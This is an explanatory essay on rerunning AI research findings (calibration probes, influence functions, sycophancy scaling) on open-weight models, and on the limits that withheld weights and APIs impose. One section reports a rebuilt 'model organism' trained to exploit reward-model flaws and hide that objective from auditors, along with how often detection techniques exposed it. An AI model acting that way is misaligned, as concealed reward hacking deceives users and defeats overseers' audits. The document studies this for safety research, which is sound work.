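Repeating the experiment requires access to a model's internals. An API may return the probabilities of a few likely tokens, which can be enough to compute P(True), but it rarely offers base models of several sizes. It also doesn't let outsiders attach a value head, read the internal activations or retrain the whole model. With downloaded weights, a replicator can do all of this and draw 30 answers per question from a version that won't change during the experiment.

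### The nearest reruns of P(IK)

Most later work replaces full retraining with a probe on the activations of an unchanged model. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), for example, implements P(IK) this way for a model that answers questions about images. A probe takes less compute, but it can find only information already in the activations, whereas full training may teach the model something new. A weak probe result therefore doesn't refute the 2022 claim.

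Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They point out that Anthropic released no code for its version. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of questions it went on to answer correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and used the difference as a direction. A new question's position along this direction is its score. They trained on trivia and tested on other subjects:

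| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.734–0.826 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.858 | 0.835 | 0.782–0.858 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732 | 0.880 | 0.732–0.880 |
| Birth years | 0.722 | 0.708 | 0.680–0.825 |
| Olympic medals | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.586–0.770 |
| GSM8K | 0.534 | 0.499 | 0.499–0.601 |

As in Anthropic's study, a signal learned from trivia carried over well to simple arithmetic and poorly to GSM8K. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) suggests that the poor results on mathematics problems come from a failure to transfer. In an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems worked on another and was well calibrated, but probes trained on logic did not work reliably on mathematics.

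Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say the signal is strongest in the largest model. The table gives limited support for a size trend, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama beats the 8-billion-parameter one on three question sets and loses on three. The two models also differ in version and post-training. The scores are positions along a line, not probabilities, so the study measures ranking but does not test calibration.

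*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) comes closest to a test across model sizes. Its probes were trained on four Pythia models to predict whether the model would recall a fact, such as a film's director. The baseline in the table always predicts the more common label.

| Pythia model | AUROC | Baseline accuracy | Probe accuracy | Share of possible gain |
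|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.551 | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| 1.4B | 0.842 | 80.3% | 83.1% | 14% |
| 6.9B | 0.857 | 74.6% | 82.7% | 32% |
| 12B | 0.846 | 67.4% | 79.4% | 37% |

Self-knowledge, as measured by AUROC, appears between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and then stays flat. The probe's gain over the baseline keeps rising with size, which Tamoyan and colleagues report as a scaling trend. But the smaller models recalled fewer facts, so the baseline of always guessing "forgotten" was right more often for them and left the probe less room to improve. AUROC is less sensitive to this imbalance, so it gives the better comparison.

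Across checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the probe was no better than the baseline before training and improved early in training. Accuracy on new facts rose more gradually.

The labels are the weak point of this study as a rerun of P(IK). The study counted a fact as known if most of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions, and as forgotten if they were in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. It left out the facts in between. A model that ranked the right name 400th could therefore count as knowing it, although it would almost never give that answer. Leaving out the middle cases also makes the task easier than predicting success on every question.

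A full rerun could use OLMo 2 at its four sizes. With 10,000 trivia questions and 30 samples per question, each model would write 300,000 short answers. The replicator would then train a value head together with the whole model, train a separate probe on the unchanged model, and report AUROC and ECE for both on trivia and on the other tasks. The results would show whether calibration on new tasks improves with size, which neither probe study can show.

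### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A classifier might predict a model's success by recognizing hard questions, without any information about that particular model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly, each model's average P(IK) was about 6 points higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right.

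Each of the two models was trained to predict both its own success and the other's. They predicted the first model's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. For the second model's success, the second model scored 0.872 and the first scored 0.846. So some of the knowledge was specific to the model, but most of the signal was shared.

Results on open models give similar or weaker evidence of such private knowledge. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier that read only the question's text, as encoded by an OpenAI model. On trivia, it predicted a model's success better than the model's own activations did for five of the six models. It did much worse than the activations on simple arithmetic and usually worse on other factual subjects, which suggests that the activations contain more than the wording of the question. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that a predictor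 trained on many models' past answers beat models trained to predict only their own success, and did no worse when it judged other models.

The OLMo suite allows a stricter comparison because it includes models that differ only in the random order of their training data. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared what these models reported about sentences with the probabilities they assigned to them. At both 7 and 13 billion parameters, a model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of models that differed only in data order. Across the wider set of models, reports from larger models agreed better with measured probabilities, including those of other models. P(True) or P(IK) could likewise improve with size because larger models are better at judging questions and answers in general. Repeating Anthropic's exchange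 of training data between two open models at each size would show whether self-knowledge specific to the model also improves.

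## Rerunning the influence-function study

A replicator can test sycophancy, faithfulness or calibration with a model and a set of questions. Rerunning the 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues also requires the model's training text, because the study ranks training texts by how much they contributed to a response. Its main claim about size is that the top-ranked texts share words with the response in a small model and share its theme in a large one. Nobody appears to have tested this claim across the sizes of an open suite. The tools to do so now exist, but work from 2026 shows that influence estimates only partly match the effect of retraining.

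### What an influence function calculates

An influence function estimates how a response's probability would change if the training data contained one more copy of a particular text. Training a new model for every candidate text would answer this directly, at an impossible cost. The estimate needs only the finished model and combines three quantities:

- The query gradient lists how fast the log probability of the response changes as each parameter moves.
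- The training gradient does the same for the model's loss on the training text.
- The curvature matrix records how sharply the average loss on all the training data bends as the parameters move away from their final values.

influence = − (query gradient)ᵀ × (curvature matrix)⁻¹ × (training gradient)

The minus sign is there because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Dividing by the number of training texts gives the estimated effect of one extra copy.

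A model with one parameter shows how this works. Suppose the model predicts the same number, θ, for everything, and its loss on a number x is (θ − x)²/2. After training on 100 numbers that average 4, it settles at θ = 4, where the curvature is 1. The query is the number 6, with the score f = −(θ − 6)²/2, which rises as θ approaches 6. At θ = 4 the query gradient is 2. For an extra training example of 9, the training gradient is 4 − 9 = −5, so

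influence = −2 × (1/1) × (−5) = 10

The estimated effect of adding the 9 is a rise in f of 10/100, or 0.1. Retraining on all 101 numbers would move θ to about 4.05 and raise f by 0.098, so the estimate is close. An extra example of 1 would have an influence of −6 and make the query slightly less likely. If the curvature were 4, the influence of the 9 would drop to 2.5, because the other training data would hold the parameter more firmly in place.

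Language models don't meet this formula's assumptions. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and the loss is almost flat in many directions, where dividing by the curvature gives enormous values. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a version of the curvature that is never negative and added a small constant, called damping. The result estimates how the model would respond to the extra text if it had to stay close to its final parameters and outputs, which can differ from the effect of retraining from the start.

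### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with a billion parameters, the curvature matrix has a billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which takes three steps:

1. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own, smaller matrix.
2. Within a layer, treat the inputs as independent of the gradients at the outputs. Two much smaller matrices can then stand in for the layer's matrix. One describes how the inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the output gradients.
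3. Take the main directions of variation from these two matrices, and measure the curvature along each combined direction again from data. This is the eigenvalue correction.

Inverting the matrix then only requires dividing by the curvature plus damping along each direction. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries. The two small matrices have 1 million and 16 million entries, and the correction adds 4 million curvatures.

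The 2023 calculation covered only the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately and hold most of the network's parameters. On the 810M model, EK-FAC matched the narrower quantity about as well as an older, much slower method, and better than a plain comparison of gradients. This check did not involve retraining or the larger models.

Scoring every training text would still take as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues narrowed the candidates in two ways. One was TF-IDF filtering, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. They kept the top 10,000 passages for each query. This filter is quick, but it removes texts that share the query's theme and few of its words, which are the texts the claim about model size is about.

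They therefore relied mainly on the second method, query batching, which scans a large unfiltered sample and compares each training gradient with many stored query gradients. Computing the training gradients takes the most compute, and batching requires doing it only once for all the queries. Compressing the query gradients made them small enough to store and caused little error. For most queries, they estimated that 5 million passages of 512 tokens would contain as many highly influential texts as the filtered set, and they scanned at least 10 million.

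### What the 2023 study found

One query came from a conversation in which the user told the assistant that it had separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness, and proposed a deal between them. The helpfulness module could give a very helpful but slightly harmful answer now if the harmlessness module could give a very harmless but slightly unhelpful one next time. The assistant rejected the deal, partly because it would encourage "a race to the bottom". For the 810M model, the most influential text was a comment about parody and misinformation that contained the same phrase. For the 52B model, it was an article about designing the objectives of AI agents, which used a cleaning robot as its example.

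The paper prints similar pairs for other queries:

| Query | Text printed for the 810M model | Text printed for the 52B model |
|---|---|---|
| A joke account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | News of a Grammy nomination for Nickelback, a band named in the query | Satire about border controls after Brexit |
| A school maths problem about selling clips | A court case about safety clips on an elevator | An explanation of averages with worked sums |
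| A search algorithm with its variables renamed A, B, C and D | A text that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same algorithm written in Java |
| "Inflation is often measured using" | An explanation of the Consumer Price Index | Study notes that mention the Consumer Price Index |

The last row is an exception to the trend. For simple facts, the top texts often contained the needed information at every model size, and for famous quotations, every model's top texts contained the quotation. The claim about size therefore applies to responses that require more than recall.

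Influence across languages also grew with model size. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for each of two English queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and calculated the same texts' influence on the translated queries. The texts' influence was close to zero in the 810M model and rose gradually through the 6.4B, 22B and 52B models.

Surprisingly, a training text's influence depended on word order, and this pattern was consistent across model sizes. In one experiment, the query was the made-up fact that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Training texts that gave the office before the name had a high influence on it. Texts with the name first had much less influence, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone. Similarly, for an English-to-Mandarin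 translation query, a text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116. Reversing each pair reduced this to 0.030.

These scores describe small changes around the finished model. Grosse and colleagues caution that a model might still learn to generalize across word orders during full training, in ways that influence functions do not capture.

### How much of the size claim rests on reading

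The evidence that influence becomes more abstract consists largely of passages that the researchers read and described. They did not always print the top-ranked passage. For the maths problem, they skipped five passages for the 810M model because these only repeated words, and printed the second-ranked passage for the 52B model. For the search algorithm, they chose the 52B model's third-ranked passage to show an interesting case. They disclose these choices and describe wider sets, such as the top 50 passages for the Bieber query, but readers cannot turn these descriptions into a score for each model size.

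They also set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, since these often looked irrelevant. If such passages are more common in small models, this rule biases the results against the size claim, because it removes some of the crudest word matches.

The printed texts account for very little of any response. In the 22B model, the top 1% of scanned passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A passage with a score of 1 would multiply a response's probability by about 2.7, but no passage reached that score for any of the eight queries whose scores the paper plots. In all six pairs of examples printed with both scores, the 52B model's text had a lower score than the smaller model's. For the query about the assistant's design, the scores were 0.126 for the 52B model and 0.681 for the smaller one. A few top texts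 may therefore represent a large model's response less well than a small model's.

The choice of layers can also change how abstract the results look. When Grosse and colleagues restricted the 52B calculation to the middle third of the layers, the top text for the inflation query was about economic indicators but didn't contain the phrase "Consumer Price Index". Restricting it to the upper or lower third returned texts that did contain the phrase. A rerun that uses only the last layer to save compute could miss abstract influence at every model size.

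The cross-language result is the most measurable part of the size claim because it compares scores across all four models and does not require judgement about themes. But it covers only two queries. Most of the other comparisons are between the smallest and largest models, so they do not show at what size the change occurs.

### What a rerun needs

A replicator needs the full weights to calculate gradients and the pretraining corpus to supply candidate texts. Llama and Qwen can't be used to test the main claim because their pretraining corpora aren't public.

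Pythia is the best choice, because all its sizes share their training data and its 1B and 6.9B models are close in size to Anthropic's two smallest. But it stops at 12B, so finding no change with size could mean that the change happens in larger models. Its English corpus also makes it a poor choice for the cross-language test. OLMo 2 reaches 32B, between Anthropic's two largest models, but its larger models trained on more text.

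Ten million passages of 512 tokens contain about 5.1 billion tokens, which is 1.7% of Pythia's training text and 0.13% of the text for OLMo 2's 7B model. If only 60 passages in Pythia's corpus were closely related to a query, a random scan of this size would include one of them on average.

The word-order test doesn't require the model's training corpus, because Grosse and colleagues wrote the test's training texts themselves. A replicator could therefore also run it on Llama or Qwen, using public web text to estimate the curvature. Using public text would add an approximation, but the test would show whether the asymmetry persists in newer and larger models.

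### Open tools and the nearest studies

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that calculates influence with EK-FAC and several other methods. In the paper's tests on four GPUs with 141 GB of memory each, the library ran EK-FAC on Qwen models from 0.5B to 110B parameters. Two other libraries, Kronfluence and Bergson, ran out of memory above 3B and 7B respectively. Part of the new library's advantage comes from compressing the gradients, which Kronfluence does not do. The new library also works with the OLMo developers' training code.

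The speeds they report allow a rough estimate of how long a rerun would take. With compressed EK-FAC, the library processed about 84 passages of 512 tokens per second at 7B and 39 at 14B. At those rates, scanning 10 million passages would take about 33 hours at 7B and 72 hours at 14B. These speeds are for a single query, but in a separate test on the 410M Pythia model, going from one query to 16 hardly changed the running time.

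OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in OLMo's training data that match part of a response word for word, and does not estimate influence. It could locate "a race to the bottom" in the corpus, but it could not connect the assistant's answer to an article about a cleaning robot. The internal direction that Yang and colleagues used to score training examples for sycophancy does not estimate influence either.

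The closest open work on several model sizes is *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026). It covers six Pythia models from 70M to 12B, draws examples from the text each model was training on at the time, and estimates their influence from the public checkpoints without retraining. The main patterns were broadly consistent across model configurations. But the measure describes how much a text contributes to training in general and does not rank texts by their influence on a particular response, so it cannot show whether the most influential texts become more abstract.

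In 2025, Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites their work and Anthropic's as a sign that influence becomes more abstract with scale, though Ruis and colleagues covered only two sizes.

The full title of *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) states that data influences models consistently across scale. But *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar in a 67M model, predicts that the influential texts will have different vocabulary and sentence structure in larger models. Both could be true. For example, adding a large body of legal text might improve small and large models on the same questions, even if the highest-ranked passages for a single response differed between them.

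### Whether the estimates agree with text search and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence estimates by removing known material from the training data. They chose four points of grammar, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", and a set of facts, such as the capital of Poland. For each kind of material, they trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another without the texts that contained it. For the test items that only the full-corpus model got right, they counted how many of the ten training texts ranked most influential came from the removed material.

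They ranked texts by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on an incorrect one, and compared three methods:

- Gradient similarity compares the two gradients and leaves out the curvature.
- TrackStar, which Tyler Chang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a simpler estimate of the curvature than EK-FAC does.
- K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction.

They used BM25 as a baseline, a standard text search method that ranks passages by the words shared with the query. It belongs to the same family as the filter in Anthropic's study.

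The results depended heavily on the material tested. In the models trained on the most text, up to 86% of the influence methods' top ten texts had the relevant grammar for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexive pronouns, their worst result. BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, matched the best influence method on one other point of grammar, and did worse on the remaining two. On facts, the best influence method reached 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia.

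BM25 did worse than that on facts, but the comparison was unfavourable to it because the correct and incorrect sentences differed only in one name, which left BM25 nothing else to search for. It improved substantially when it ranked texts by the correct sentence alone. Sindlinger and colleagues also note that Tyler Chang and colleagues found BM25 better than TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a fact. Ruis and colleagues found such texts among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

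An influence estimate may be right even if it fails to retrieve a text that states the fact. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten texts mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, while 19% mentioned both. Seeing "Paris" often may make a model more likely to answer "Paris" whatever the question. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%, so models could often answer from other evidence. For grammar, most of the top texts that lacked the exact construction were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn when to use "himself".

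K-FAC did best on all four points of grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest. Changing the method will therefore change which texts rank highest, so a replicator should use the same method at every model size. The optional step of rescaling every gradient to the same length seems to favour very short texts. About 22% of the top texts for facts were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date.

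Liu and colleagues compared influence scores with retraining more directly. They briefly trained three models further on 512 passages from Wikipedia. They then repeated this training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and recorded how the loss changed on 64 other passages. The table shows the rank correlation between the influence scores and these changes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

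| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, reduced | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Bergson's version of full EK-FAC scored 0.68 on GPT-2 and 0.43 on Qwen2.5, so the software matters much less than the method. AdamW-influence did better because it tracks a text's effect through later training updates. But it requires the optimizer's internal state from the step when the model trained on that text. Someone who has only a released model's final weights would have to use EK-FAC or a similar method.

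EK-FAC's scores were lower for the two larger models. The three models come from different families, with one training run each, so the decline may be unrelated to size. If accuracy does fall with size, that could explain part of the abstraction trend. Errors would push word-matching passages down the list and let unrelated ones in, so the top texts would share fewer words with the query even if nothing else had changed. However, random errors would not produce passages on the same theme, and the texts printed for the 52B model usually share one.

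These checks cover continued training and small models, but not the pretraining of a large model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* describes a check with 270 models, each retrained without a different group of texts, and notes that this would be infeasible at a larger scale. It also cautions that influence scores may not predict the size of retraining's effect and can miss redundancy. If 50 sentences teach the same rule, removing any one may change nothing, even though removing all 50 would change the model.

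### A test of the abstraction claim

Sindlinger and colleagues saw one sign of the predicted change. As they increased the training data, the top texts for reflexive pronouns included fewer exact examples and more related constructions. But reflexive pronouns were only one of four points of grammar, and the runs with the most data also used a larger model. A proper test needs several model sizes and raters who do not know which model each passage came from.

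Six Pythia models would suit the first version: 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. Scanning 10 million passages with all six would take about a week on four processors, at the speeds Liu and colleagues measured on Qwen models of similar size. OLMo 2 could then extend the test to 32B.

The replicator could take 40 queries from the full set that Grosse and colleagues printed, or write similar ones if there are too few of a kind. Half should involve reasoning, code or role-play, and half should be simple facts and quotations, where the 2023 study found little change with model size. Every model would get the same queries and responses and the same random sample of passages, with no text search beforehand. The damping rule, the layers and the treatment of passages with only a few influential tokens should also be the same.

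For each query, the replicator would collect the ten top passages from each model, the ten that BM25 ranks highest in the same sample, and ten random ones. That makes 3,200 query-passage pairs. Three people would rate each pair in random order, without knowing where the passage came from, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (same theme or same kind of reasoning). The replicator should tell them to give no credit for shared words alone, and measure word overlap separately with a program, for example using the BM25 score. The replicator should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole queries, as with the topics in the sycophancy questions.

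Word overlap and theme need separate scores because a single score for abstractness could not distinguish the possible outcomes:

| Word overlap as size grows | Theme rating as size grows | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Supports the 2023 claim |
| Falls | Falls | The estimates are getting noisier, or influence is spreading over more texts |
| Rises or stays flat | Rises | The texts are more relevant, but not because the model relies less on shared words |
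| Stays flat | Stays flat | No sign of the trend in this range of sizes |

The text-search baseline shows how closely passages match the theme when they are chosen only for shared words. Suppose the average theme rating rises from 1.2 at 410M to 2.5 at 12B, and BM25's passages also average 2.5. The large model's passages would then be no closer to the theme than BM25's, and would support the claim only if they had much less word overlap. Random passages show how raters score passages with no real connection.

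The replicator should also repeat the retraining check of Liu and colleagues at each size, using the same passages and training settings. If EK-FAC matches retraining equally well at 410M and 12B, growing error probably doesn't explain a change in the top texts. If the match gets worse with size, falling word overlap would be weak evidence, and the claim would depend on whether the theme ratings rise despite the extra noise. Pythia's untrained checkpoints provide another control, since any passage that ranks highly before the model has learned anything must do so because of the calculation.

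## What withheld weights and training details leave unverifiable

Reruns on open models show how far the 2022 and 2023 findings carry over to other models, but not whether the original measurements were right, because Anthropic never released the models behind them. With the weights, researchers could settle most of the remaining questions about how those models behaved. To explain the behaviour, they would also need the training text and the preference data.

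| Withheld item | Questions it would settle | What outsiders have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of each size | Do the published scores repeat? Did the small models favour one answer letter? | Open suites with different training |
| Pretraining corpus | Did the base models learn to agree from web discussions? Had they already trained on the test questions? | General descriptions and printed excerpts |
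| Preference data and reward models | Did the reward models score agreement above correction? | The public comparisons, which are only part of the data |
| Prompts and context distillation | Had the models with "zero RLHF steps" already learned to act as assistants? | The long assistant prompt, without a record of which models trained on it |
| Intermediate RLHF steps | Would the turn at 13 billion parameters move with more or less RLHF? | DPO checkpoints for small Pythia models |
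| Decoding access (control over sampling, and every token's probability) | How close was each answer to changing? | Printed prompts and sampling settings |

Releasing the weights would also provide decoding access, since anyone can read the probabilities from a downloaded model. A developer could instead offer decoding access without releasing the weights. A release of the finished assistants would not include the intermediate RLHF models, because they are separate files.

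### Four explanations for one failed rerun

Suppose sycophancy rises steeply with size in a closed series and stays flat in an open one. At least four explanations fit:

- **A different corpus.** The closed models may have trained on more discussions in which people agree with each other.
- **Different post-training.** The closed assistants may have learned from raters who rewarded agreement, while the open ones learned from a language model's judgements.
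- **A different test format.** A changed phrase, option order or scoring rule may have hidden the trend or created it.
- **An error in the original.** A bug, a letter preference or an unlucky training run may have produced the published curve.

If the paper prints its original test in full, a replicator can partly explain a failure to reproduce the trend by running that test on the open models. If the trend then appears, the difference in test format probably explains the disagreement. If it doesn't, the models may differ or the original finding may be wrong, and telling which requires running the closed models again. Separating the effects of the training corpus from those of post-training would also require the closed base models, because post-training did not create the trend if they already showed it.

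Errors are much easier to find in work on open models. Anyone can download the FLAN-T5 models and check the suspicious scores in the 2024 chain-of-thought rerun. If Anthropic had made a similar mistake with its own series, outsiders could only have guessed at it from a plot.

### What an API cannot do

An API (application programming interface) lets a program send text to a model on the developer's servers and receive a reply. This is enough to show that a behaviour occurs. However, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that closed models in their current form are generally unsuitable for measuring or comparing models' behaviour.

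Testing a scaling claim requires models of every size in the series, but Anthropic's API offered only one, and Bentham and colleagues couldn't tell whether that model had been part of the original study.

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which performance at recognizing prime numbers changed by as much as 60% over three months in 2023. Commercial systems also often add hidden instructions, filters or web search to the model, so a low sycophancy score could come from one line in a prompt that the replicator never sees.

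The tests also need control over the answer format. A service that accepts only complete messages and returns only text does not let a researcher add the fixed phrase that the chain-of-thought test puts after the reasoning, or compare the probabilities of only the answer letters.

Some services return probabilities for the most likely tokens, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21 Labs, that returns the probability of a token the user chooses. If a service lists the five most likely tokens and the token a replicator needs is not among them, the replicator learns only that it is less likely than the fifth. Prompting the model for the probability doesn't solve this, because the number it writes may differ from the probability it assigns.

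### OpenAI's withdrawn base models

The main evidence that sycophancy does not always grow with model size came from OpenAI's base models, and it has also become hard to check. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and 2023 announcement together list shutdown dates of 4 January 2024 or earlier for all eight models in the first sycophancy rerun. OpenAI scheduled the two replacement base models from the 2023 repeat, babbage-002 and davinci-002, for shutdown on 28 September 2026. Neither appears in OpenAI's later list of models awaiting shutdown, which is consistent with their having been shut down.

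The replacement could also have misled anyone who reran the old code. OpenAI announced that from January 2024 it would automatically redirect requests for the original base models ada and babbage to babbage-002, and requests for curie and davinci to davinci-002. A script that compared the four original sizes would then have tested each of the two new models twice, and would have found no difference between "curie" and "davinci".

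Researchers had less warning in March 2023, when OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would end support for its Codex models that Thursday. *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. One Codex model, code-davinci-002, was among the base models in the sycophancy rerun. An OpenAI spokesperson said Codex had been a free, limited beta from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. The company then let researchers apply for temporary access.

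OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require less. That gives researchers time to finish a study, but not to check it years later. With open weights, they can avoid this problem by keeping their own copy of the exact files.

### Rebuilding a result on open weights

A developer can keep its own models private and still reproduce a finding on another developer's. Anthropic did this in December 2025 with the model from its auditing game, in which four teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Anthropic had trained the original model to exploit flaws in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide that it was doing so.

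*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model organism from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the new model and its training data. The replication used the original synthetic documents about reward-model flaws but replaced the original SFT and reinforcement learning with DPO. The new model exploited flaws that its DPO data left out, and it hid its objective from automated questioning. The main behaviour therefore carried over to a different model and training method.

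Two techniques for exposing the objective had success rates close to zero in 100 attempts on the rebuilt model. In the original model, having it write the user's next message revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a passage about an assistant's strange behaviour worked in 11.4%.

The result for the first technique is weak evidence of a difference. At a true rate of 1.2%, 100 attempts would all fail about 30% of the time. For the second technique, with a true rate of 11.4%, the chance of that is below 1 in 100,000, so it did work less well. The change of starting model, the use of DPO or the new training in concealment could explain this. Sheshadri and colleagues also left out a tag that the original team had put before each synthetic document. Anthropic has the original model and could test these explanations one at a time, but outsiders cannot.

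The rebuild covers only one model size, so it sets a precedent for sharing a finding but doesn't check a scaling curve. Anthropic could provide that check without releasing any weights by running its original code on Pythia or OLMo 2 and publishing the scores beside those of its own models. If outside researchers reran the test on the same suite and got different scores, the likely cause would be the test format or an error in one team's code.

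### Estimating influence without the model

An outsider who lacks a model's weights can train a proxy model and calculate influence scores on it instead. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They retrained each target model on 50 random subsets of its data and measured the rank correlation between the actual results and those predicted from a proxy's influence scores.

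| Target | Proxy | Proxy's size relative to target | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 100% | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | Very small GPT-2 | 3% | 0.104 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | Deeper ResNet-9 | 228% | 0.277 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.099 |

A similar design mattered more than a similar number of parameters. Training the proxy to imitate the target's outputs made little difference, so API access would add little here. The GPT-2 correlations are low even for a proxy with the target's exact design, so DistilGPT2 matched a weak estimate.

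This remedy doesn't work for Anthropic's influence study, because Zhang and colleagues trained every proxy on the target's own training data, and Anthropic withholds the training data for its models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* names the kinds of source the company uses, including web crawling, licensing and its own products, but researchers can't search a list of sources for influential passages. It would also be circular to use a small proxy to test the 2023 study's claim that influential texts change with model size, because the method assumes that these texts are similar for small and large models.

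### Access for outside evaluators

Developers can let outsiders test a model without giving them a copy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of model access:

- **Black-box access** covers prompts and outputs. It would be enough to rerun a simple hint test.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. Calibration, P(True) and the opinion questions need this.
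- **White-box access** adds full activations, gradients and fine-tuning, as the P(IK) and influence studies require.

Most evaluators get much less than the highest level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals and training data as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Evaluators also often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that the safety organization Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

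Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR is free to challenge in public. The METR employees still have no access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information.

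CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the arrangement is meant for assessing the company's advanced models, safety practices and risk management. It doesn't give replicators any right to the research models of 2022 and 2023. Anthropic also still decides who gets access. A month earlier, it declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

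Even so, similar terms would suit a rerun. Researchers could submit a script, Anthropic could run it on every model size it still has, and both could publish the scores. Because the models are old, no release deadline would limit the work to a week.

### Releasing superseded models

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* extend this to models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", and acknowledge that retiring models restricts research on them. The promise doesn't include publishing the weights, and it doesn't clearly cover the research series, which Anthropic used before the promise and never released.

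Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but has kept it in service. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paid users can still reach the model and others can request it through the API. Anthropic makes no similar commitment for every later model, citing the cost of serving models, which grows roughly in line with their number. That is a good argument against running dozens of old models on company servers, but it doesn't apply to downloads, because users pay for the computing themselves.

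Misuse is the most serious general objection to publishing weights, because developers can't recall them and users can train away safeguards. Developers have also become more careful with outside testers. After incidents in third-party environments, Anthropic asked organizations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

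The objection is much weaker for base models from 2022. OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model, which anyone can already download, took nearly five times as much training compute, by the usual formula, as the 52-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's calibration study. Assistants trained only to be helpful are a harder case because they may comply with harmful requests. Anthropic could release only the base models, which would be enough to recheck most of the calibration results and the claim that base models become more sycophantic with size.

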